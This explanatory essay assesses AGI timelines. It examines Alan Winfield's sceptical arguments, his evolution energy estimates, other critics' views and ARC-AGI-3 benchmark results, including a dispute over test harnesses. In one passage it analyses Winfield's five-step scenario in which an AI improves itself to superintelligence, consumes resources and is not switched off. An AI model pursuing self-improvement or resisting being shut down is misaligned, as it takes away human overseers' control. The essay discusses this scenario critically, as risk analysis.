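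They had moved their dates later during 2025, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved them earlier again because coding systems had improved faster than they expected. In November METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that, on this estimate, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows its development.

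The new estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't check it. But to their credit, these forecasters revise their dates when new data come in rather than repeating one fixed number of years. Still, dates that move so much within a year need wide margins of error.

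### Wider uncertainty or later dates?

Forecasters have erred in both directions, so adding a fixed number of years to every date would not correct their forecasts. Early AI scientists expected AGI too soon, while recent panels have underestimated AI's performance on several benchmarks. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the record is a reason for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any forecast of AGI, and the error in their spreadsheet does not change this conclusion.

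Becoming less certain leads some people to expect AGI later and others to expect it sooner. Suppose one person gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving within five years and another gives it 1%. After reading about the history of such forecasts, each decides there is an even chance that their own reasoning is worthless, in which case they would fall back on the 20% from the earlier example. The first person's forecast drops to 55%, and the second's rises to 10.5%. The optimist's forecast changes by far more percentage points, but the sceptic now thinks AGI within five years is about ten times as likely as before.

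In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter essay from November 2026, Zvi applies similar reasoning to plans. He gives fully automated AI research in 2027 a little less than a 50% chance. He argues that a plan is bad if it depends on this happening in 2027, or on it not happening.

To judge whether 20% was a sensible figure to fall back on, one has to look at what current systems can and can't do and how fast they are improving, because the record of past forecasts can't settle the question.

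## Why does Alan Winfield think human-equivalent AI is far off?

Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, bases his doubts on what machines lack rather than on the record of failed forecasts. He writes about human-equivalent AI, meaning an AI or robot with a human's general competencies. According to UWE Bristol's *Alan Winfield*, he earned a doctorate in digital communications and led a software company before joining the University of the West of England in 1992. He co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory there and has worked on swarms of simple robots and the ethics of robotics.

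### Kurzweil's date and Winfield's reply

Winfield was already criticising wild predictions about AI on his blog in 2006. His best-known reply is to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Kurzweil has kept to this date since at least 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. *How's that Singularity coming along?* (2006) discusses the bet. Kurzweil bases his prediction on the exponential growth of computing power, and expects engineers to get much of the software by studying the brain.

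In February 2014 the *Observer* interviewed Kurzweil, by then a director of engineering at Google, and newspapers announced that robots would outsmart their makers in 2029. Winfield replied on 7 March in *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), published on Robohub. He respected Kurzweil's inventions but thought him "profoundly wrong", and suspected that Kurzweil wanted to live long enough to see his prediction come true. Winfield gave five reasons why he was confident that robots would not be smarter than humans within 15 years.

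Kurzweil could win his bet with Kapor in 2029 and Winfield could still be right about robots. The bet is about typed conversation, and a machine could pass that test without being able to make a bed.

Winfield took his case to the *Guardian* that summer. Winfield (2014), in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, wrote that people who expect ever cleverer machines to overwhelm humanity are wrong. He had not changed his mind by 2017, when he talked about "present-day, rather unintelligent AI" at a debate covered in Prospect's *Does AI pose a threat to society?*

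Winfield makes his fullest statement in a 2019 book chapter, *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, where he says that robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029, 2039 or 2049. He gives the same five reasons as in 2014, almost word for word, and still says he is confident only about the next 15 years, which from 2019 means until 2034. He gives no separate argument for the much bolder claim about 2049. He also cites a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some point in the 2040s, an outcome that his claim about 2049 rules out.

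### Many kinds of intelligence

Winfield starts by asking what "as smart as humans" means. Intelligence isn't a single quantity that a person or animal has more or less of. People have the logical kind that helps with IQ tests, and they have emotional intelligence, which he thinks is just as important, especially for making decisions. They also have theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or intends.

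This is a good reason not to announce AGI because a system has done well in a mathematics contest. It is a weaker reason to expect a long wait, since one method of training might produce several of these abilities at once. For example, psychologists test theory of mind with stories such as one in which Anna puts her chocolate in a drawer and goes out, and her brother moves it to the fridge while she is away. When asked where Anna will look for it, very young children tend to say the fridge. In 2024 James Strachan and his colleagues reported that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, did at least as well as people on stories about false beliefs, but worse at recognising when a character had said something tactless. Its training data probably included many similar stories, so the results may exaggerate how well it would understand a real colleague. Still, GPT-4 had no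 separate program for theory of mind.

The difficulty of defining intelligence also affects Winfield's own forecast. If "smarter than humans" has no clear definition, nobody will be able to check in 2049 whether he was right.

### A body and a childhood

Winfield also argues that human intelligence depends on having a body. He cites the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard, and says engineers would have to design a robot's body and mind together, as they evolved together in animals. For example, a pair of mechanical legs with no motor or computer can walk down a gentle slope if its joints and weights are right. The shape of the legs produces a gait that a program would otherwise have to control. Winfield says engineers don't know how to design a whole robot this way.

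This is a strong argument about robots but a weaker one about AGI, since many definitions leave out physical work. Proving theorems and writing software have turned out not to need a body, though having one probably helps with finding one's way around. Realtid's *Oxfordprofessorn* (2026) reports that Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, likes to say that today's models can't even find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house.

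The next difficulty is the time human intelligence takes to develop. When people say "as smart as a human", they usually mean an educated adult, and a baby needs about twenty years of development and care to become one. Winfield adds that even if someone had already built a robot with the potential for human intelligence, it might not have enough time to develop by 2029.

That would be true if every robot had to grow up alone and at a child's pace. But a thousand simulated robots could together collect twenty years of practice in about a week, and engineers could then copy what they learned into a real one. A British company says its humanoid robot learned to walk in 48 hours of virtual training, according to BNT's *Британска компания твърди, че е създала AI мозък*, a 2026 Bulgarian television report. This is only the company's claim, and walking is a small part of what a child learns while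 growing up.

Winfield knows from his own work that robots that do well in simulation often fail in the real world, because the simulation leaves things out. Roboticists call this the reality gap. He has also found that each small improvement in a simulation's accuracy takes more resources than the last. Roboticists are making progress, and in November 2026 Robohub reported a training method that lets robot swarms, which Winfield also studies, reliably use in the real world what they learned in simulation. Simulation is less help with nurture, though, because children learn a great deal from adults who correct them, and parents can't be made to teach a thousand times faster.

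### Marble without a design

Winfield argues that faster computers won't produce human-equivalent AI unless somebody knows what to build. In his best-known comparison, computing power is like the marble needed for a cathedral. Builders need a lot of it (he suggests 150,000 tons), but they also need a design, and the tools and know-how to turn the drawings into a building.

He is right that computing power isn't enough, as the early history of AI showed. But the comparison leaves out training. No amount of marble will arrange itself into a cathedral, but when a network learns to predict text, an algorithm uses computing power to find parameters that no person could have written down. More computing power can therefore replace some of the design. People still have to choose the network's structure, its training data and its training goal, and it is an open question whether they have chosen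 well enough to reach AGI.

In a comment under the original blog post, Winfield wrote that he was sure "no silver bullet" would solve AGI, because he didn't think the problem was reducible. Predicting the next word has come closer to being a silver bullet than he expected. Developers used that one task, with some further training, to produce systems that translate, write software and explain chemistry.

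Some experts share Winfield's view of computing power but disagree with him about dates. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away* (2026) that scaling up language models will not give them real intelligence. Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" praised methods that make good use of computing power, agrees that such power is not the core of intelligence. He thinks AI will have to learn from experience, as a child does, and that this still requires breakthroughs. Yet he puts the chance of human-level AI at 25% within five years and 50% within fifteen, according to IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, a Japanese article from 2025. Fifteen years from then is 2040, nine years before the last of Winfield's dates.

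In 2014 Winfield gave a further reason, which he left out of the 2019 chapter. He knew of no very large research project that brought together all the disciplines involved. One candidate, Robot Companions, was shortlisted for ten years of European Union funding but didn't get it. Money for AI is no longer scarce. Russell says investment has already reached fifty times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But much of it pays for larger models and data centres rather than research on bodies and childhoods.

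### Learning in general

Winfield calls his last reason "the hard problem of learning and the even harder problem of consciousness". He concedes that consciousness isn't necessary. A philosopher's zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, would be intelligent enough. But he thinks a robot does need the human ability to learn something, generalise it and apply it to a completely different problem.

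Of the five reasons, this one bears most directly on today's systems, which have partly solved general learning, a problem that was unsolved in 2019. A language model can apply a pattern from its training to a problem it wasn't trained to solve, and it can learn the rules of an invented game from a page of instructions. But without a separate form of memory, it retains nothing about the game in the next conversation. Continual learning is the most obvious ability still missing.

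### As far off as faster-than-light travel?

In the 2019 chapter, Winfield compares the gulf between existing AI and AGI with the gulf between today's spacecraft and practical faster-than-light travel. He thinks the AI gulf may be even wider, because physicists have at least proposed faster-than-light drives consistent with general relativity, whereas nobody has a theory of general intelligence.

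His example is the Alcubierre drive. It would shrink the space in front of a ship and expand the space behind it, so the ship would arrive sooner than light travelling through ordinary space. But the original design needs a huge amount of negative energy, which nobody knows how to produce. The theory mostly helps physicists see how far they are from building one. So we can't judge how close a machine is by whether we have a theory of it.

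Another important difference is that nobody has ever observed anything travelling faster than light, while billions of people are generally intelligent. Hans Moravec similarly pointed out that birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built a plane.

Engineers have often built things before anyone had a good theory of them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained the limits on what any heat engine can do. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox decades before scientists established that germs cause disease. The atomic bomb supports Winfield's view, since nobody would have built one without knowing about nuclear fission.

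Trial and error works best when each trial takes little effort and the results are clear. A mine owner could easily see whether a new engine pumped more water. AI researchers have that kind of feedback for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a program. They have much less of it for running a school or bringing up a child, where success takes years to judge. They may get a long way without a theory on some tasks but need one for others. The lack of a theory also makes it hard to know how much work remains, which is a reason to be very uncertain about 2049.

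Winfield describes three broad approaches to building AI: designing an intelligent machine, reverse-engineering the brain, or letting an intelligent machine evolve. Evolution could work without a theory, and it is attractive because nobody would have to understand the result, but Winfield objects to the resources it would require.

### What would it cost to evolve a mind?

In artificial evolution, a computer creates a population of virtual creatures and tests how well each one does a task. It keeps the best, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats the process for many generations. Winfield, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* (2014), gives the energy this uses as:

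E = g × p × e

Here g is the number of generations, p is the number of creatures in each generation, and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. He gives the example of a simple robot whose artificial brain has about 100 neurons. With 100 robots in each generation and 1,000 generations, an ordinary workstation might finish in ten hours and use 9,000 kilojoules. That is 100,000 tests at 90 joules each, or 9 joules an hour for each robot when spread over the ten hours.

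He then scales up from a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and about 5,000 connections between them. A human brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion connections, so he multiplies the hourly figure by ten billion to a trillion. He adds that the true factor is probably higher, because a more complex creature takes longer to test.

Winfield (2014), in *Estimating the energy cost of evolution*, estimates that simulating and testing one human-scale creature would take about 0.1 exajoules (EJ). An exajoule is a billion billion joules. He doesn't show how he got this figure, but at the top of his range it would correspond to testing each creature for about 11,000 hours, or 15 months. He multiplies it by a million to allow for all the creatures, generations, competing species and failed attempts. He calls this multiplier very optimistic, and it is, because his small robot already needed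 100,000 tests, which leaves only a factor of ten for everything else.

| | Energy |
|---|---|
| One human-scale creature, simulated and tested | 0.1 EJ |
| The whole process, a million times as much | 100,000 EJ |
| All human energy use in 2010 | 539 EJ |
| A 946-megawatt data centre running for a year | 0.03 EJ |

Evolving a human-equivalent AI would therefore take all the energy people use for nearly 200 years at the 2010 rate. The data centre in the table is Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranked in September 2026 as the largest in operation. It would need more than three years to test a single creature and over three million years to complete the whole process.

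These numbers are very uncertain. Winfield assumes that a human-equivalent AI needs roughly as many neurons and connections as a person, and admits that this is "almost certainly not a safe assumption". He also bases his figures on 2014 computers. If computers became a thousand times more efficient, the total would fall to 100 EJ, or about ten weeks of human energy use in 2010.

Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to artificial evolution, which isn't how companies build language models. Evolution makes random changes to a large population and discards most of the results. Training usually improves a single network, and the algorithm calculates each small change instead of trying random ones, so it doesn't need Winfield's factor of a million. A company that spent a year training one model on all of Colossus 2 would use 0.03 EJ, less than a three-millionth of his total. His estimate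 is a good argument against the idea that AGI will simply evolve in a computer, but it doesn't count against the systems that most people now expect to become AGI.

Winfield says that AlphaGo used about 50,000 times as much energy as Lee Sedol in a two-hour match. AlphaGo still won, so high energy use doesn't stop a machine from winning.

### What natural evolution shows

Winfield also tried to estimate how much energy natural evolution used to produce humans. For an upper limit, he took all the sunlight that living things have ever captured, about 5.7 trillion EJ. For a lower limit, he added up the food energy used by seven groups of human ancestors, from single-celled organisms to early hominids, and got about 8,000 EJ. The entries in his table multiply out to only about 790 EJ, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point. This doesn't affect the 100,000 EJ, which he worked out separately.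 But with the corrected lower limit, the upper limit is seven billion times the lower one, a range too wide to be of much use in estimating how much energy evolution actually used.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a flaw in other writers' argument that AGI is within reach because engineers should be able to produce human intelligence if a blind process like evolution could. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one planet in a trillion, anyone wondering about the question would still live on a planet where it had appeared. Human evolution is therefore not enough to show that intelligence evolves easily.

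The intelligence of crows and octopuses, which evolved largely separately from that of humans, is evidence that avoids this problem. People would be here to ask the question even if crows were stupid, so clever crows are some evidence that evolution can produce at least a crow's level of intelligence without extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about the later steps to human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that human evolution should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible. How much more depends on unsettled questions about how observers should reason from their own existence.

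They also estimated how many calculations a computer would need to repeat evolution. They put the number of neurons in all the world's animals at about 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and imagined simulating a billion years of their activity in a single year. A very simple model neuron takes about 1,000 calculations for each second of activity, so this would need 10³⁷ calculations a second. Allowing for simpler and more detailed models, they gave a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time could do 10¹⁶. At the rate computers were then improving, another century would have added about 15 zeros, just enough to reach the bottom of the range.

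This supports Winfield, but engineers wouldn't have to repeat everything evolution did. They can plug a computer into the mains instead of evolving cells that make energy from food, and they can select for intelligence directly, while evolution also selected for things like resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say such shortcuts might remove 5, 10 or 25 zeros from the estimates, but they can't tell which. Even the low estimate would still require about 100 billion modern AI chips with 5 zeros removed, while removing 25 would bring the high estimate down to about 10,000 chips. Winfield's factor of a million is a guess at the same reduction, so his 200 years could be far too long or far too short.

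### Five ifs

Winfield has a separate argument about whether superintelligent AI is a danger. He thinks it would threaten humanity only if five things all happened:

1. People build human-equivalent AI.
2. That AI comes to understand fully how it works.
3. It uses this knowledge to make itself superintelligent.
4. The superintelligent AI starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

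He concludes that the risk is "not impossible" but improbable. That conclusion depends on the probability of each step, which he doesn't give. If each step had a 30% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a chance of about 0.2%. If each had an 80% chance, the figure would be 33%.

Only the first step is about when AGI will arrive. In the second, Winfield argues that an AI would need to know everything its designers knew and then have an insight they had missed. This seems too strict, because people improve language models without fully understanding how they work, and an AI might be able to do the same. On the third step, he expects each gain in intelligence to be harder than the last, which would slow the process down. He could not have had the 2026 evidence needed to judge whether AI is already speeding up AI research.

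Winfield (2014), in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, explains why he thinks people worry too much. He asks readers to suppose that someone invents faster-than-light travel within a hundred years, and to imagine all the terrible ways people might misuse it. By the end they will want to ban the research and forget about climate change. A frightening story can make people forget that its premise is hypothetical. The warning is fair, but its strength depends on his claim that AGI is similarly remote.

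### The toddler's blocks in 2026

In 2019 Winfield accepted that some machines could already beat any human at chess or Go and others translated better than most people. He called them all narrow AI because each did one thing. Language models no longer fit that description. Russell, who also thinks AGI is several breakthroughs away, calls their flexibility unprecedented in the history of AI.

Winfield illustrated what AI lacked with the example of a toddler who discovers that wooden blocks can be stacked, banged together or stood on to reach a bookshelf. A current language model can easily list these uses and suggest others, but it learned them from what people had written about blocks rather than by playing with them. A robot that could discover these uses for itself in an unfamiliar nursery would be much closer to what he had in mind.

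He also said that a human-equivalent AI would have to create new knowledge. If even some of the mathematical proofs OpenAI published in October 2026 are new and correct, AI has begun to do this, at least in a subject where others can check the results. He said it would also have to learn over years, which current systems don't do.

His remaining requirement, that AI understand meaning and context, is harder to judge. In UWE Bristol's 2023 interview, *Professor of Robot Ethics Alan Winfield shares his views on AI advancements*, he says systems like GPT-4 "have no understanding whatsoever of the outputs they generate". Today's models understand many sentences if understanding a sentence means being able to translate it, answer questions about it and notice when it is absurd. If Winfield means something more, he would have to explain how to test for it.

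He gave that interview after signing an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He was worried about fake text and video and about the carbon emissions from large models, but not about machines becoming more intelligent than people. He gave no date for human-equivalent AI, so he may no longer hold the forecast he made in 2019.

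## What do other sceptics think current systems lack?

Other critics agree with Winfield that today's AI lacks something essential, but they disagree about what it is. Their candidates include a theory of the mind, the ability to learn quickly, a grasp of the physical world, a body and a lasting memory. Some of these claims can now be tested, and the results since 2025 have supported some critics more than others.

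### A theory of the mind

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They were replying to Kurzweil, who expects a "singularity" around 2045, when machines will be so far beyond human abilities that nobody can predict what follows. Allen and Greaves thought this might happen one day but would be "a very long time coming". The online collection *Existential risk from AI* reprints the passage.

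AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045, mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. A computer chip has billions of identical transistors, but evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job. They added that major breakthroughs come at irregular intervals, so nobody can predict their dates from the trend in computing power.

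Cannon (2011) gave an early reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can model and simulate a system without understanding it, for instance by scanning it. Scanning hasn't produced an intelligent machine, but developers of language models have made much progress on Allen's third route without that understanding.

Allen and Greaves wrote that the best medical programs of 2011 held a huge amount of detail about the human body but couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. Current language models can make this inference. The pair's point about breakthroughs has held up better, since few people expected the transformer, the network design behind language models, before Google researchers published it in 2017.

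### Learning a new task quickly

François Chollet, the software engineer who created Keras, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, argued in 2019 that AI researchers were wrong to measure how well a system did a task, because with enough training data a developer can produce great skill at almost any single task. He instead defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks", according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*. If one person needs five hands to play a new card game well and another needs 5,000 to reach the same level, they end up equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently.

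Chollet turned this into a formula. Without its technical details, it comes to:

intelligence = difficulty of the new task ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how much the task differs from anything the system has encountered before. Chollet averages the result over many tasks. Extra practice increases the denominator, so a system can't raise its score just by practising more.

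He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that practice would help as little as possible. In one of the original puzzles, the solver sees several three-by-three grids, each paired with a nine-by-nine grid. The rule divides the large grid into nine blocks, one for each square of the small grid. Where the small grid has a coloured square, the matching block contains a copy of the whole small grid, and every other block is black. So if three coloured squares form an L, the large grid has three small Ls arranged in an L. The solver then gets a new small grid and has to produce the matching large one exactly. The solver doesn't need to know any facts or words, only basic ideas such as copying and position.

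ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, has puzzles of the same kind but with several rules at once. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. ARC Prize is the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. Scores on both have risen very fast:

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
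| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Best models | Over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Part of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores came from what Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call refinement loops. A system proposes a rule, tries it on the examples and revises it when it fails. They still thought that the reasoning of leading models depended on how much the models already knew about a subject. ARC Prize's testers had noticed one model using the right colour names for the numbers in a grid without being told which number stood for which colour, presumably because it had seen ARC puzzles in training.

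Refinement can work without a language model. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a purely symbolic program that searches for rules in a way Simon would have recognised. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. When they combined it with the neural network that had won the previous year's contest, the combined system scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard, better than either alone.

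A sceptic commenting on *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post about the early results, argued that a system must be able to solve such tests to be AGI, but that solving them isn't enough. By that reasoning, the scores below 1% that every leading model first got on ARC-AGI-3 were good evidence that they all lacked something, but the later scores are weaker evidence that nothing is missing.

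### A game without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 environment shows the player a picture made of coloured squares and offers a few actions, without explaining what the actions do or how to win. According to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*, the games rely only on basic concepts like cause and effect and the fact that objects still exist when they are out of sight.

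In the environment tu93, the player is in something like a maze, with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a special run in which Astra could write and run its own code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Human testers had to work out the layout, the combat and the patrols without a computer to help them.

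About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people can solve every one. For each level, ARC Prize calculated the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system loses points if it needs many more actions than the median, so one that scores 0.5% may have finished more than one level in 200. Counting actions fits Chollet's definition, because each action gives the player more experience of the game.

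In its best conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By ARC Prize's measure, it learned these games more efficiently than a typical person. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines began to finish the games. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2" for shortening a mechanism drawn in colour 10 to a length of two.

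That is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have memorised. But the action count covers only the experience Astra gained during the game. Chollet's formula also counts what a system starts with, and Astra had already been trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Outsiders also don't know how much it had practised on similar games.

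### The dispute over 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra's 62.7% and the much more famous 99.9% come from the same model on the same set of games, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends the model's choices back. Each game takes many separate requests, and the only information available to the model from earlier requests is what the harness passes back to it.

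With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward any notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also let it keep its hidden reasoning from earlier requests, and shortened long conversations through a process called compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

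Before Astra came out, OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said it was puzzled by the low scores of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol had solved old mathematical problems and finished a Pokémon game. No leading model had got past the first level of one ARC game, but with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol completed all six levels.

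TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The article also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness, which is still an eightfold rise.

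The standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model works under the same conditions. The adapter is a better guide to what Astra can do in practice, since its features give no hints about the games and are also available to people who use Astra through OpenAI's own software. The large gap between the two scores suggests that Astra's main difficulty in the standard harness was keeping track of what it had already worked out, rather than working it out. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with nothing but its own notes.

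### Is Astra an AGI?

ARC Prize doesn't think its test can answer this question. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games are a small sample of skills. Unlike most jobs, they have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing the result. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where nobody has set the goal in advance.

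OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that AGI was here, but this was more a personal view than an official one. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no such formal claim in its launch materials. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and the evidence that Astra meets this standard is mixed. It scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks, but only 41.4% on a test of automating whole workflows.

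The consultancy Forrester did call Astra AGI, but only at the first of four stages. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes this stage as a system that works within a particular field under close supervision. Most of the definitions discussed so far would exclude a system that needs such supervision. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* adds that Forrester's analysts admit that Astra's learning lasts for only one session and that it collaborates unreliably. The same article reports that the AGI Society found the published evidence insufficient. The society distinguished abilities that Astra had failed to show from abilities that nobody had tested.

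Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbols, was impressed by GPT-6 Astra on the day it launched. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the system builds symbolic models of its surroundings. But he says nobody knows how robust this ability is. He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and to do best where a computer can check the answer. He also complains that OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works, which makes its limits harder to predict.

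Marcus's point about robustness is hard to answer from ARC-AGI-3 alone. A new employee who understands one filing system can usually cope with a slightly different one, and with a colleague who ignores the system. Nobody breaks the rules in ARC-AGI-3's games, so they can't show whether Astra could do the same.

Chollet now expects AGI sooner than he did. In a 2024 podcast he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because language models drew money and attention away from other ideas. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* repeated the remark in 2026, but it is a poor guide to his current view. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said after Astra's release that progress was twice as fast as he had expected, and brought his forecast for AGI forward. His reaction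 carries some weight because he designed the test to expose the weakness of language models.

### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta before he left to start his own company. He thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI. In his view they lack a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what would happen after each possible action. For example, a child about to pull a tablecloth can imagine what will happen to the plates.

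LeCun supports this with a calculation that he has often given in talks. Developers train a large language model on about 30 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words it reads. At around three bytes each, that is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has taken in:

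16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

So a small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the model has from nearly all the useful text on the internet. LeCun concludes that text alone can't be enough.

The obvious objection is that most of what a child sees is repetitive, since a wall, for example, looks much the same from one second to the next. LeCun answers that repetition helps, because a system can learn only from data in which some parts predict others. But people blind from birth also grow up to be intelligent, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters most. They do learn about objects by touching them and moving around, so their case is less of a problem for the broader view that intelligence needs contact with the physical world.

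LeCun's alternative is to train networks on video to turn each scene into an abstract description and predict how that description will change. They don't have to predict every pixel, which would waste effort on unpredictable details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In 2025 his group at Meta trained one of these networks on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The network could then make an arm in a new laboratory pick up and move unfamiliar objects, by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the best. It often failed, and the tasks were very simple, but it had needed remarkably little robot data.

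Other companies have since taken up world models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that in November 2026 Google released Genie 4, which generates three-dimensional environments where robots and software agents can train. This supports LeCun's view that world models are useful. His claim that language models can't form them looks weaker, because Astra tracked objects, worked out rules and predicted the results of its actions in games it had never seen. But those games were simple grids, which are much easier to predict than a spilled glass of water.

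### Meaning and bodies

The linguist Emily Bender doubts that a system can learn what words mean from text alone. She and Alexander Koller made the argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages, until it can cut the cable and pose as one of the two people. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it cannot give useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus had learned the form of the language but not its meaning, which connects words to things outside the language.

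Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got nonsense. Current models give sensible advice. Bender can reply that they were merely trained on a lot of text about bears, which the octopus never saw, and that readers supply the meaning themselves. This may be right as a claim about meaning. But the story was persuasive because the octopus failed when something new happened, and current models fail in this way much less often. Many of them also learn from images and the results of running programs, so they don't fit Bender and Koller's description of a system trained only on text.

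Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI systems often get the right answer for the wrong reason, a concern that is easier to test. In 2025 she and her colleagues gave models simple ARC-style puzzles about concepts such as one thing being inside another, and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The best model matched people at producing the grid when it received the puzzle as text. But its stated rules relied more often than people's on superficial features, such as the numbers that stood for the colours, and such rules can work on one puzzle but fail on another.

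Astra's replays are some evidence against this, since a system that relied on the wrong features would have trouble finishing level after level in so few moves. Nobody has yet shown that Astra relies on the right features outside games.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks current systems lack manual dexterity. In 2025 he criticised companies that hoped to teach humanoid robots by showing them videos of people at work. The human hand contains about 17,000 touch sensors, and videos don't record what these detect. Brooks's best evidence is an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, in which a woman took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. With her fingertips numbed by anaesthetic, she took about four times as long, though she could see perfectly well and had done it many times before.

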